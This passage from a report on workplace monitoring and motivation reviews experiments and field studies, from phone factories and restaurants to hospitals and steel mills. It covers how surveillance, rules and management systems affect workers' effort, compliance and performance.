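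Neither message made a practical difference to what people intended to do over the next week or the next six months. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small advantage for the autonomy-supportive message over the controlling one. These results do little to support the claim that forceful language backfires, at least for a short text.

The setting may have left little room for an effect. On average, participants already kept their distance, intended to continue and felt little defiance, and they had been reading similar appeals for months. A few sentences from a researcher are also a much weaker treatment than the way a supervisor treats people every day. The study measured intentions, so it could have missed a difference in behaviour.

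Across the whole sample, people who believed in the value of distancing intended to do more of it, with correlations above 0.4, and were much less defiant. Guilt and fear of disapproval had no relation to people's plans to distance over the next week and a weak negative relation to their plans for the next six months. These correlations are consistent with self-determination theory, but people's beliefs were not randomly assigned. Someone who thinks the virus is dangerous will both value distancing and plan to do it, whatever tone the government takes.

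### Making oversight informational

An employer who must inspect work can still choose what to say about it, how to say it and what to do with the results. The experiments support some of these choices better than others.

The best-supported way to make oversight informational is to tell people what they did well. Positive feedback raised both free-choice time and reported interest by about a third of a standard deviation in the 1999 meta-analysis, and even Cameron and Pierce agreed that praise helps. But an inspector also has to report mistakes, and the theory predicts that bad news about competence will reduce interest, even when it is called feedback. Deci's participants heard encouraging remarks about the puzzles they had failed, but it is harder to be encouraging about work that has to be redone.

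Ryan's study of undergraduates and Koestner's study of young painters support avoiding pressuring language, which takes almost no effort. The pandemic experiment suggests that employers should not expect much from wording alone.

Koestner's informational message also gave a reason and acknowledged the children's feelings, so his experiment cannot show which part helped. In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci, Haleh Eghrari and colleagues tested these elements separately. They gave students a boring task and varied whether the experimenter explained its purpose, admitted that it was dull and avoided pressuring them. Students who received more of these elements were more willing to return to the task in their free time. Those who spent more time on it also tended to feel better about it, whereas the opposite was true among students who received fewer elements. The experiment is useful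 here because inspected work is often dull, but it did not involve surveillance.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Civey Robinson combined 41 studies in 2008 and found that giving people choices raised their intrinsic motivation, effort and performance. An employer could apply this by letting a painter choose whether to send photographs or have a midday visit to prove that he has sanded. That would be an extrapolation, because the studies mostly concerned choices within or between tasks rather than choices about how to be checked.

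The consequences attached to an inspection are harder to remove. The American fund-raising company's weekly list of bad pledges could have given callers feedback on their work, but it also cost them part of their bonuses. Cognitive evaluation theory suggests that callers would have taken the list better without the deduction. But the list alone might not have deterred callers who had invented pledges, and the company did not test whether it would.

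## Electronic monitoring in factories, restaurants and hospitals

Monitoring in workplaces has produced more varied results than laboratory experiments on surveillance, most of which last less than an hour and use tasks that matter little to anyone. Employers monitor workers for months or years, in jobs the workers know well. Output in a Chinese factory rose when managers could see less of the work, while American restaurants earned more after they started monitoring for theft. Hospital staff cleaned their hands far more often while electronic badges tracked them, but after the tracking stopped, they apparently did so less often than before it began.

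### What the phone workers were hiding

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a plant in southern China with 14,000 employees, then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its managers wanted all work to be visible in order to expose problems and spread good ideas. The production floors were open from end to end, hat colours showed rank, and a whiteboard beside each line displayed hourly output.

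Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so he placed three Chinese-born students there as ordinary operators. Only three managers knew who they were. In a month the students collected about 800 hours of observations, which they dictated to him during their breaks.

The students' new colleagues soon taught them two ways of doing the job, a quick one for normal use and the official one for when a manager or customer came into view. Operators were supposed to peel off one barcode label at a time, stick it on the board and scan it once the board was finished. They actually scanned the labels while they were still on the roll and stuck them on in batches, which one student judged at least four times faster. Many operators wore one glove or cut off the fingertips, and changed into full pairs when a customer visited. One student counted 17 people at 13 stations that were supposed to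 have one each, and the surplus workers waited in a rest area during important visits. On another line, an operator wrote 240 units on the whiteboard every hour without checking the actual count.

This was not shirking, since the company paid operators a flat rate per shift and a line that finished early only had to stand and wait. Operators used the quick methods to meet rising targets but hid them from managers, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. They hid the methods because managers tended to blame any problem on operators departing from the posted procedure, and because they had no data to prove that their own way was better. One operator said that hiding kept everyone happy, since managers saw what they wanted to see and the line met its targets.

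The open floor made hiding easier, because operators could see an approaching manager from far away and switch to the official method in time. Bernstein noticed that output fell when managers actively supervised a line. He called this a reverse Hawthorne effect, after the supposed tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them.

### A curtain around the line

Bernstein later returned to run an experiment on the lines making 3G data cards, about 16 in all, each with a day crew and a night crew. He had planned to make the work more visible. But when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator told one of Bernstein's students that the crew would be much more productive if curtains closed them off completely. He decided to test her idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines worked inside curtains for five months, while managers could still walk in and continued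 to follow output by computer.

| Lines | Defect-free units per hour before | Units per hour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the curtain (4 crews) | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Without it (28 crews) | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units relative to the others, or 11.5 percent. Bernstein describes the improvement as 10 to 15 percent, but his estimates are lower when they allow for lasting differences between individual lines, at 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7 to 8 percent. The true size is uncertain because only two lines had a curtain. To avoid overstating the precision of his results, he also reduced the data to averages for the periods before and after the change. This gave an estimate of 21 units, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 40.

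The night shift's results are some evidence that output did not rise simply because the crews enjoyed being special. Night workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, yet their output rose too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because crews swapped between days and nights about once a month.

Operators gave three reasons for the gain and thought them about equally important. They could fix temporary problems without waiting for an engineer, try out ideas before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or lookouts. On the first day, for example, one crew began copying down English error messages that nobody on the line could read. An engineering manager helped translate them, so operators could then fix simple faults themselves. Workers also learned their neighbours' jobs and helped out wherever parts piled up.

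This differs from motivational crowding out, because the operators were willing to work well all along. Being watched did discipline them, but it made them follow the posted procedures, some of which were slow. An employer who thinks control has damaged morale might try to appear more trusting, but that would have done little for these production lines unless she also let operators change how they worked.

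The curtain hid the operators' methods but not their results, so the experiment does not show that people work better without any monitoring. The improvement also depended on operators knowing more about the work than the people who wrote the rules. A procedure that looks pointless may protect against faults that appear only after a device has left the factory, and the count of defect-free units would not reflect those faults. Bernstein also could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season came first and the factory then reorganized its lines.

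### Theft in restaurants

Waiters in American restaurants can also hide theft from managers. In one common fraud, a customer pays for a drink, and the waiter then uses the computer to move it to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same drink. This lowers the first bill, and the waiter keeps the difference.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied five chains, with 392 restaurants in total, that installed software to detect signs of theft by waiters in sales records. Each week the software sent managers a report naming the waiters involved, but only in cases too blatant to explain away. The chains installed it at different times, mostly depending on when the supplier's team was available, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. The supplier also ran it on older sales records to measure theft that managers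 had never seen.

| Per restaurant | Average over the period | Change after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft identified by the software, per week | $108 | −$24 |
| Total revenue, per week | $43,697 | +$2,975 |
| Drink sales, per week | $8,879 | +$927 |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | +0.3 percentage points |

Revenue rose by more than a hundred times the fall in identified theft. Some of the increase may be money that waiters had been stealing undetected. But waiters who could no longer steal may also have sold more and served customers better to earn larger tips, since tips usually grow with the bill. The rise in tips supports this second explanation, because the researchers measured tips only on card payments, and recovering stolen cash would not make customers who paid by card tip more.

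Almost all the improvement came from people who kept their jobs. Managers seldom fired the waiters named in the reports, partly because training replacements was expensive. Waiters linked to theft in the older records did become more likely to leave, while the others worked about two hours more per week.

The published version of *Cleaning House* also considers other explanations, including that employees had a stronger sense of fairness or believed managers were watching everything more closely. The software supplier began sending managers weekly rankings of their waiters at the same time. These rankings are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because they left out bartenders, who improved too.

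There is no sign that resentment cancelled out the benefits. Resentful staff could have served customers worse, but sales and tips both rose. The software targeted dishonesty, like the checks on false pledges in the call centre, and honest waiters could work as before. Pierce and colleagues could not see whether employees stole more food or stock instead, so they may have overestimated the gain in profit.

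### Badges and clean hands

Hospital staff know they should clean their hands around every contact with a patient, but they often do so less than half the time. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that gave staff electronic badges to record when each person used a sanitizer dispenser.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports data on more than 5,200 caregivers who wore tracking badges. In the 17 days before tracking began, they used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day per bed. At launch, the average rose 62 percent, to 46, while use by staff without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then slowly declined. After three years it had returned to the level of the first month of tracking, which was still far above the level before tracking.

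Units that had complied more before tracking also gained more from it, whereas among the online workers a new limit did the most harm to the motivated half. Perhaps staff who already cared about hygiene saw the badges as support for a goal they shared, but the researchers did not measure what staff thought of the badges.

Some units later stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, use in these units had averaged 35 times a day per bed before the study and fell to 28.4 after tracking ended. The article also gives 28.4 as the average for all units before tracking, so the number may be a mistake in one of the two places. In their own summary, the researchers also report that compliance fell below its original level.

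The pattern Deci looked for with his puzzles seems to have appeared here after years of real work. In *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Hengchen Dai suggests that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so they had neither when tracking stopped. She adds that the researchers have no data on the underlying psychology.

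Two other explanations are at least as plausible. Staff may have concluded that the hospital no longer considered hand hygiene important once it stopped tracking it, much as parents in Haifa may have learned from the fine that the owner was lenient. Things may also have already been going badly in the units that stopped. Hospitals do abandon tracking for this reason. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit that removed a system of personal bracelets after it failed.

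Even if the figures are right, the fall of 6.6 uses a day after tracking ended is much smaller than the rise of 17.6 when it began. Hospitals that keep tracking their staff therefore have little reason to worry about this fall, but hospitals planning a short campaign do have reason to.

Human observers can also have a large effect on behavior. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where staff cleaned their hands on 64.7 percent of the required occasions when observers were present, but on 40.3 percent when only an electronic counter was running. Inspectors who rely on direct observation will therefore overestimate compliance.

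### Effort moves to what is measured

A nurse in a hurry could press the dispenser lever and barely rub her hands, so dispenser counts are an imperfect measure of hand hygiene. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks gives the agent a reason to put less effort into the rest.

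A painter on a fixed wage, for example, is happy to work six hours a day and does not mind how he divides them. The homeowner asks for four hours of painting and two of sanding, and he agrees. Beyond six hours he gets tired, so that a day of t hours costs him 2.5(t − 6)² dollars' worth of discomfort. The homeowner can count painted walls but cannot see sanding, and she offers a bonus worth $10 for each hour of painting. With p hours of painting, his gain from the bonus is

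10p − 2.5(t − 6)²

Moving an hour from sanding to painting earns him $10 and takes no extra effort, so he stops sanding. He also works longer, until the strain of another hour offsets the $10 it pays. That happens after eight hours, when 5(t − 6) = 10. The homeowner now gets eight hours of painting, twice as much as before, but the paint will soon peel because the walls weren't sanded.

The painter likes the homeowner as much as he did before the bonus. He now works a third longer, though only on the task she can measure, so this is not crowding out. A friendlier tone or a better explanation of the bonus would not bring the sanding back. She would have to find a way to reward sanding too, give the two tasks to different people, or return to a fixed wage.

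The last option suggests another reason why employers leave so much out of contracts, which is that rewarding one part of a job can ruin another. Falk and Kosfeld thought employers might do it to show trust. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a principal may do it even with agents who do not care about trust.

Shifting effort from one task to another is not always harmful. Pierce and colleagues apply the same model to the restaurants, where waiters could earn money by stealing or by giving good service. Monitoring made theft less profitable, and tips already rewarded good service. On a fixed wage, the waiters would have had no financial reason to put the spare effort into service.

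### Coins, punctuality and resentment

In most workplaces, it is hard to tell whether workers have shifted their effort to other tasks or withheld it in anger. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, tried to separate the two by hiring students to identify euro coins. They monitored only mistakes, with either mild or harsh penalties, but also recorded whether the students were punctual and whether they stole any coins. Under the harsh penalties, the researchers checked one of each student's four boxes, and a student who had made more than two mistakes in it lost a final payment of €15.

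According to *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, monitoring reduced the students' mistakes only if the penalties were harsh, but it made them substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. About one in ten stole coins, whether or not anyone was checking their work.

As the multitask model predicts, the harsh penalties improved what the employer measured and worsened something she did not measure. The results of the mild penalties are harder to fit into the model. If these students had neglected punctuality to concentrate on the coins, they should have made fewer mistakes, but they did not. In a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, Belot and Schröder conclude that the students were retaliating for being distrusted. Resentment does not explain everything either, since students who wanted revenge could also have stolen more. Perhaps they felt that lateness, unlike stealing, was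 a fair response.

Both explanations also fit the online workers, who skipped fewer pictures but made more mistakes, and the Liberian drivers, who drove faster but took less care of their trucks. If the monitored part of a job did not improve, the agents probably did not move their effort there.

### Averages across many studies

Any one workplace may be unusual, but two teams have combined the research on electronic monitoring at work. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, covered 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers reported more stress whatever form the monitoring took, but had better attitudes when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

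Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) analysed 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Counterproductive work behaviour is misconduct that harms the employer, such as theft or deliberate slowness.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | +0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
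| Counterproductive behaviour | +0.09 |

These relationships are weak. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, a correlation of 0.1 would mean a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two groups. In surveys, part of the link with stress and misconduct may also exist because employers monitor people more closely in stressful jobs or after they have misbehaved.

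The result for performance contradicts the older view, reported in Siegel's dissertation, that monitoring generally makes people work better. The result is compatible with the large gains in restaurants and hospitals, where employers monitored a specific, common failing that staff could correct at once. An average over many kinds of job and monitoring can be close to zero even if some employers gain a lot and others lose. An employer therefore learns less from the average than from asking what her own staff are failing to do and whether she can measure it.

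### Monitoring by algorithms

A person once had to read most monitoring records, but software can now also judge the work. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compares monitoring by humans and algorithms in four experiments with nearly 1,200 people. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored and evaluated them. Those monitored by the algorithm complained more and performed worse.

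In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under an algorithm and said they would be more likely to resist it. Both reactions were weaker when the algorithm's stated purpose was to help employees improve, which fits the earlier experiments on informational feedback.

By contrast, Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in the earlier paper *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people were more willing to accept tracking when only technology was involved, because they worried less about what others would think of them. The two results may be compatible. People may prefer being recorded by a machine to being watched by a manager, but object when the machine judges the quality of their work.

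We do not yet know how much this affects ordinary jobs. The experiments on generating ideas were short. The call centre was imaginary, so participants may have overstated their reactions, as others seem to have done in the hypothetical version of the control game.

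## Steel mills run by control and by commitment

A company that watches its workers closely often also gives them narrow jobs, little training and no say in how the work is done, so researchers who compare whole factories are comparing many practices at once. This lets them detect effects that appear only when practices are combined, but it makes it harder to tell which practice caused a result.

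### Two views of the worker

In *The Human Side of Enterprise* (1960), the management professor Douglas McGregor described two sets of assumptions that managers make about workers. Under Theory X, the average person dislikes work, avoids responsibility and has to be directed and threatened. Under Theory Y, effort comes as naturally as rest, and people direct themselves towards goals they are committed to. McGregor suspected that managers who believe Theory X often produce the behaviour they expect. Workers who are never allowed to use their judgement lose interest in the job, and their managers take this as proof that they needed supervision.

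Walton (1985), in *From Control to Commitment in the Workplace*, turned a similar contrast into two strategies for running a factory.

| | Control | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Each worker has one small, fixed job | Teams share a broad set of tasks |
| Standards | A minimum that everyone must meet | Ambitious targets that keep rising |
| Pay | A rate for the job | Pay for skills, often with a share of the gains |
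| Supervision | Many levels of managers assign and check work | Few levels, and supervisors who advise teams |
| Job security | Labour is a cost to cut when orders fall | Some assurance of employment or retraining |
| Information | Workers learn little about the business | Managers explain costs and consult workers |

Walton illustrates the contrast with two plants in the same division of an American chemicals business. They made similar products with similar technology. The commitment plant was among the division's best performers and had fewer managers. In the control plant, workers pressed newcomers not to do more than the minimum. Supervisors had given up hoping for more and helped workers keep the industrial engineers from raising the standards. The plant also suffered walkouts and sabotage.

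Comparing two plants provides weak evidence, especially since the successful one was new and the other old. Walton also praised the airline People Express, which ran into heavy losses and was sold the following year. He acknowledged that policies designed for committed workers can leave a company worse off than control would if the workers lack that commitment.

### Arthur's minimills

Jeffrey Arthur looked for the two strategies in American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. He sent the mills a questionnaire in 1988–89 and sorted the answers by cluster analysis, which groups cases by their similarity across many measures. According to *The link between business strategy and industrial relations systems*, the mills fell into two broad types, one that emphasized cutting costs and one that emphasized employee commitment. The mills also had two kinds of business strategy. Some made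 a few products in large quantities as cheaply as possible, while others were more flexible and competed on something other than cost.

Arthur (1994), in *Effects of Human Resource Systems on Manufacturing Performance and Turnover*, then compared 30 mills, 16 of which he classed as control and 14 as commitment. The commitment mills needed fewer hours of labour per ton of steel, wasted less metal as scrap and lost fewer workers.

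Arthur also found that high staff turnover went with poor performance in the commitment mills but not in the control mills. This makes sense if commitment mills rely on what their workers know. A mill that gives workers small, fixed jobs can replace them easily, so it risks less by annoying them.

The comparison covers only 30 mills, and the mills chose their own systems. Mills that make several complicated products differ from mills that make one product in bulk, regardless of how managers view their workers. This difference probably made the commitment mills look worse, at least on labour hours, since varied production usually takes more work per ton.

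### Thirty-six finishing lines

Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, reduced this problem by studying a single process, on 36 production lines owned by 17 companies. Each line unrolls a coil of thin steel, treats the strip and rolls it up again. The end of each coil is welded to the start of the next so that production never has to stop. Seven or eight operators run most lines, and the main measure of their performance is uptime, the share of scheduled hours the line runs.

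The researchers visited the lines, interviewed managers, workers and union representatives, collected 2,190 monthly records, and sorted the lines into four systems (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995, *Old Dogs and New Tricks*).

| System | Typical practices | Share of lines, 1992 | Estimated uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Narrow jobs, strict supervision, none of the newer practices | 17% | 88% |
| 3 | Teams in which few workers take part, some meetings or shared information | 42% | 90.5% |
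| 2 | Wide participation in teams, regular training | 31% | 91.6% |
| 1 | All of these, plus careful hiring, incentive pay, job rotation and job security | 11% | 94.2% |

A line in System 1 was down for about 6 percent of its scheduled time, half as much as a line in System 4. Ichniowski and Shaw estimate that the difference was worth about $173,000 a month per line, after the cost of the practices. On their visits, they saw that the gains tended to come from operators who watched the line more carefully and suggested improvements.

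The estimates allow for differences in age, machinery, maintenance and the quality of the incoming steel. Some lines also changed system during the study, so the researchers could compare them with their own past. In this comparison, uptime was 2.5 points higher under System 3 than under System 4, and 3.5 points higher under System 2, almost the same as in the comparison between lines. Better machines are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

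However, no line switched into System 1. The largest estimate comes from four lines that had the full system throughout, so nobody knows how they would have run without it. Among the lines that did change, older ones tended to adopt the new practices when they faced closure, often under new managers. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may try harder under any system, and a new manager may make other improvements. The researchers looked for other changes that could explain the gains and found none, but they could not measure fear of closure.

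### Why practices seem to work in bundles

In the 1995 version of their paper, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi reported that adopting a single new practice had no effect on productivity. Economists call practices complementary when each is worth more in the presence of the other:

gain from both together > gain from the first alone + gain from the second alone

Suppose the operators of a finishing line know how to prevent a common stoppage, but the change would make one of their jobs unnecessary. Suppose also that preventing the stoppage would raise uptime by 2 percentage points, and that holding team meetings lowers it by 0.2.

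| | No job security | Job security |
|---|---|---|
| No team meetings | 0 | 0 |
| Team meetings | −0.2 | +1.8 |

Job security and meetings work only in combination. Operators without job security go to the meetings but keep quiet, and if there are no meetings, nobody asks them what they think, even when their jobs are secure. A manager who tried each practice separately would conclude that neither works. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument about job security and teams.

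Group incentive pay has a similar weakness, because each member gets only a small part of the reward for their own effort and may leave the work to others. Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear argued that it works better when a firm also hires carefully and holds regular meetings, where workers can monitor each other. System 1 therefore includes a good deal of monitoring, much of it by colleagues rather than a foreman.

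Complementarity would also explain why mills with poor systems keep them. Changing one practice at a time brings no improvement, but changing everything at once is expensive and uncertain. Supervisors have to learn to coach teams instead of giving orders, and workers may suspect that a reorganization will cost them their jobs. Kathryn Shaw says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity* that some companies change only after they "bottom out".

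The steel data fit this account but don't prove it. Practices that usually appear together are hard to separate statistically, and a good manager might introduce all of them even if only a few helped.

Combining work practices does not always help. Frick, Goetzen and Simmons (2013), in *The Hidden Costs of High-Performance Work Practices*, followed a German steel plant as it introduced teams and performance pay in different production units. Absence fell in units that had only one of the two. The predicted absence rate was 4.01 percent in units with both, compared with 3.32 percent in units with neither.

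The bonus scheme suggests why. Team pay could not exceed 140 percent of the regular wage, so workers earned nothing for extra output once they reached that limit, which gave them a reason to take unauthorized days off. Teamwork made this possible because teams could cover for absent members. Three quarters of work accidents happened in the first half of the month, when workers were rushing to meet their targets, and more than 70 percent of days of absence fell in the second half.

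The right bundle also depends on what a line makes. Ichniowski and Shaw (2009), in *Insider Econometrics*, describe a study of 34 minimills in which problem-solving teams raised productivity more on lines with complex products. All of the lines with the most complex products adopted teams, compared with only 23 percent of those with the simplest. Operators who roll plain reinforcing bars have fewer problems to solve, so a mill gains less by asking for their ideas.

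### Beyond steel

*The Impact of Human Resource Management Practices on Turnover* (Huselid, 1995) surveyed nearly a thousand American firms in many industries. Firms that made more use of what Huselid called high performance work practices, such as careful hiring, training and pay linked to performance, had lower staff turnover, higher productivity and better financial results. Firms one standard deviation higher in their use of these practices had about $27,000 more in sales per employee.

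James Combs and colleagues combined 92 such studies in 2006 and estimated a correlation of about 0.20 between the practices and firms' performance. The relationship was stronger for whole systems than for single practices, and stronger in manufacturing than in services. Both findings are consistent with the steel studies. In 2017 George Saridakis and colleagues also found a positive relationship in a meta-analysis limited to studies that followed firms over time, but there were few such studies.

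Most of this research compares different firms at one moment. Profitable firms can afford training and job security, so the practices may be a result of success. Ichniowski conceded in *Human Resource Management Systems and the Performance of U.S. Manufacturing Businesses* (1990) that his models could not rule this out. In 2005, Patrick Wright and colleagues tested which came first, using 45 business units of one company. The practices were about as strongly related to a unit's past performance as to its later performance, and once the researchers took past performance into account, little of the relationship with later performance remained.

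Even a gain in productivity may not raise profits. Cappelli and Neumark (1999), in *Do "High Performance" Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?*, used data on American workplaces from before and after the practices spread. They found that the practices raised labour costs per employee, but they found only weak evidence of higher productivity. On these figures, workers gained from the new systems and their employers roughly broke even.

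### Measuring output in commitment systems

The comparison between control and commitment is less informative about monitoring than the two names suggest, because managers of the most innovative finishing lines knew their uptime to a fraction of a percent, and part of the operators' pay depended on results. The minimill company Nucor has one of the lowest staff turnover rates in its industry. Lumen Learning's *Motivating Steel Workers Works* credits this to a system that gives employees real power, but the same system penalizes low performers through their pay.

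These companies mainly reduced their supervision of methods. They told workers what to achieve and measured the results, but gave them more freedom over how to do the work. The Chinese phone factory made the same change on a small scale when it put curtains around its lines, since managers could still track output by computer.

The steel studies cannot measure the hidden cost of control because System 1 and System 4 lines differ in training, hiring and pay as well as supervision. Operators on System 1 lines may contribute more because managers trust them, but also because they know more and have someone to share that knowledge with.

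### More tracking in India, fewer approvals in Pakistan

In two experiments, researchers chose at random who would change practices, so the results can't be explained by successful firms choosing better ones. The results appear to support opposite recommendations.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai and published the results in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Many of the plants kept few records. Yarn lay in unsorted heaps, and mechanics repaired looms only after they broke down. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant. They stayed another four months in the randomly chosen treatment plants to help managers introduce 38 practices. Staff began recording each defect, loom downtime and stock levels, and managers met daily to review the figures.

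Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. If closer tracking offended the workers, the damage was much smaller than the benefit. Most of the owners had let only relatives make important decisions. Afterwards, the owners delegated more to their plant managers, apparently because better records made it safer to trust them.

In Punjab, Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues studied 600 officials who buy ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer ink, for government offices. The officials needed an auditor's approval before paying for a purchase, and the auditor could ask for more documents or delay the decision. The government shifted authority from the auditors to a randomly chosen group of these officials, who could then spend more cash without approval. The auditors could demand from them only the documents on a fixed list.

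*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, published in 2021, reported that officials with more authority paid about 9 percent less for goods of the same quality, the opposite of what a fear of corruption would suggest. A separate offer of performance pay had little effect on average.

Suppliers charge more when they expect to be paid late. Removing an auditor's checks therefore saves the amount his delays add to the price, minus the overcharging his checks prevent. The savings were larger where auditors had tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, since such delays add more to the price. Where auditors did not cause delays, greater authority did little to lower prices, but performance pay did lower them.

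This suggests that control raises performance when the information it produces goes to someone who benefits from better work and can act on it, which could reconcile the two experiments. The Indian owners kept the profits from fewer defects and could have a loom repaired. An auditor in Punjab didn't gain from a lower price or lose from a delay, so his power to refuse cost more than it saved.

The starting points may also have mattered. The Indian plants had almost no records and the Pakistani offices had a great many rules, so each may have been moving towards a sensible middle. The type of intervention may have mattered too, since the Indian one mostly added monitoring while the Pakistani one mostly removed a restriction. But the differences between auditors within Punjab are direct evidence that the effect of control depends on who holds it.

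### Enabling and coercive rules

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether written rules frustrate employees or help them do their jobs. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued that the studies conflicted because researchers had counted rules without distinguishing between kinds. Coercive rules are meant to force effort and compliance out of reluctant employees, while enabling rules help people who want to do the work well. Adler and Borys borrowed the distinction from machine design, where engineers can make equipment either foolproof or easy for a skilled user to understand and repair.

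| Feature | Enabling rule | Coercive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Workers who find a fault in the procedure can help to correct it | Any departure from the procedure is an offence |
| Internal transparency | Workers know the reasons for each step | Workers know only the steps |
| Global transparency | Workers can see how their task fits into the whole | Workers see only their own task |
| Flexibility | Workers may depart from the rule when the case requires it | Workers need permission for every exception |

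Adler had seen detailed rules of the enabling kind at a car plant in Fremont, California, which General Motors and Toyota ran together. General Motors had closed the plant in 1982, when about a fifth of the workforce was absent on a typical day. The joint venture rehired most of the same people. Its procedures specified the work down to the movements of each hand, but teams of workers timed the tasks, wrote the procedures themselves, and revised them when someone found a better way. Absence fell to 3 or 4 percent. The rules were only one of several changes, since Toyota's approach also included a promise to avoid layoffs and the workers had just lived through a two-year closure.

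The distinction plausibly sorts several of the cases in this report. Operators in the phone factory could not correct a slow procedure, so they hid their improvements. Officials in Punjab could not predict what an auditor would ask for next. In the Indian plants, a logged defect led to a discussion of its cause the next day.

Like "controlling" and "informational", these labels can fit any result after the fact. The four features help because a researcher can check them before measuring performance, for example by asking whether workers may change a procedure.

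A harder problem is that enabling rules depend on workers and managers wanting roughly the same thing. A caller who invents pledges would invent more of them if free to depart from a procedure. Most organizations have one set of rules for workers who share their managers' aims and workers who don't, and managers who have just discovered a fraud tend to write the next rule with the cheat in mind. The Punjab reform shows one way to limit the burden of such a rule on everyone else. Auditors could still check purchases, but the reform restricted what they could ask for.

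## How bureaucratic control leads to more control

A manager who discovers a fraud may respond with a strict rule. Employees who used to go beyond their duties may then do only what the rule requires. When results get worse, she can easily conclude that the rule was too loose and want a stricter one. Sociologists have argued since the 1940s that control can in this way produce the behaviour that seems to justify more control. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, called this process a vicious circle.

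The argument began as a reply to Max Weber, who considered bureaucracy superior to other ways of running a large organization. In Weber's ideal type, officials get their posts through technical qualifications and follow general rules for each class of case, so they don't need instructions every time. His critics asked how people respond to working under such rules.

### Rules that become ends in themselves

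An office that handles thousands of cases has to be predictable, so it trains its officials to follow the rules. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, reprinted in a later version in *Sociological Theory*, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and forget what the rules are for. He called this the displacement of goals.

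One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone as a member of an American expedition.

People who receive this sort of treatment complain. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon spelled out what happens next. Officials who expect complaints want to be able to defend every decision, and the safest defence is that they followed the rule. The loop is:

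demand for reliable work → officials follow rules for their own sake → they handle unusual cases badly → the public complains → officials and their superiors rely on the rules even more

Crozier notes that the last step is only implicit in Merton, who did not ask why organizations keep using rules that work badly, or why these organizations don't deteriorate indefinitely. Merton drew on published examples and other scholars' ideas and did not follow any office over time, so his essay describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates. The mechanism differs from most explanations of crowding out because the officials do harm by following rules too closely, without being resentful.

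### A gypsum plant under a stricter manager

*Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954) describes a plant that mined gypsum and made it into wallboard. Gouldner and a team of researchers observed the plant from 1948 to 1951. Under its old manager, known as Old Doug, supervisors were lenient and workers cooperated in return. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern. Workers could change jobs within the plant, use company materials for repairs at home, and do light work in the sample room while recovering from an injury.

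Old Doug died in 1948. *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) reports that his successor, Peel, ended these privileges, formalized discipline and increased supervision. Workers lost their motivation to obey and put less effort into their jobs. Two years after the researchers arrived, when another manager had replaced Peel, the workers went on a wildcat strike, which their union had not authorized.

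Gouldner thought that impersonal rules initially make close supervision easier to bear, since a foreman can say that he is only applying the rule. But a rule also tells workers the minimum they can get away with. If a homeowner writes into the contract that each wall needs half an hour of sanding, a painter who used to sand until the wall was smooth now knows when he may stop. In March and Simon's restatement, this completes the loop:

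close supervision → tension → impersonal rules → workers learn the minimum → they do only the minimum → closer supervision

Rules also gave foremen and workers something to bargain with. A foreman could overlook an offence in return for effort, and workers could insist on a rule when it suited them.

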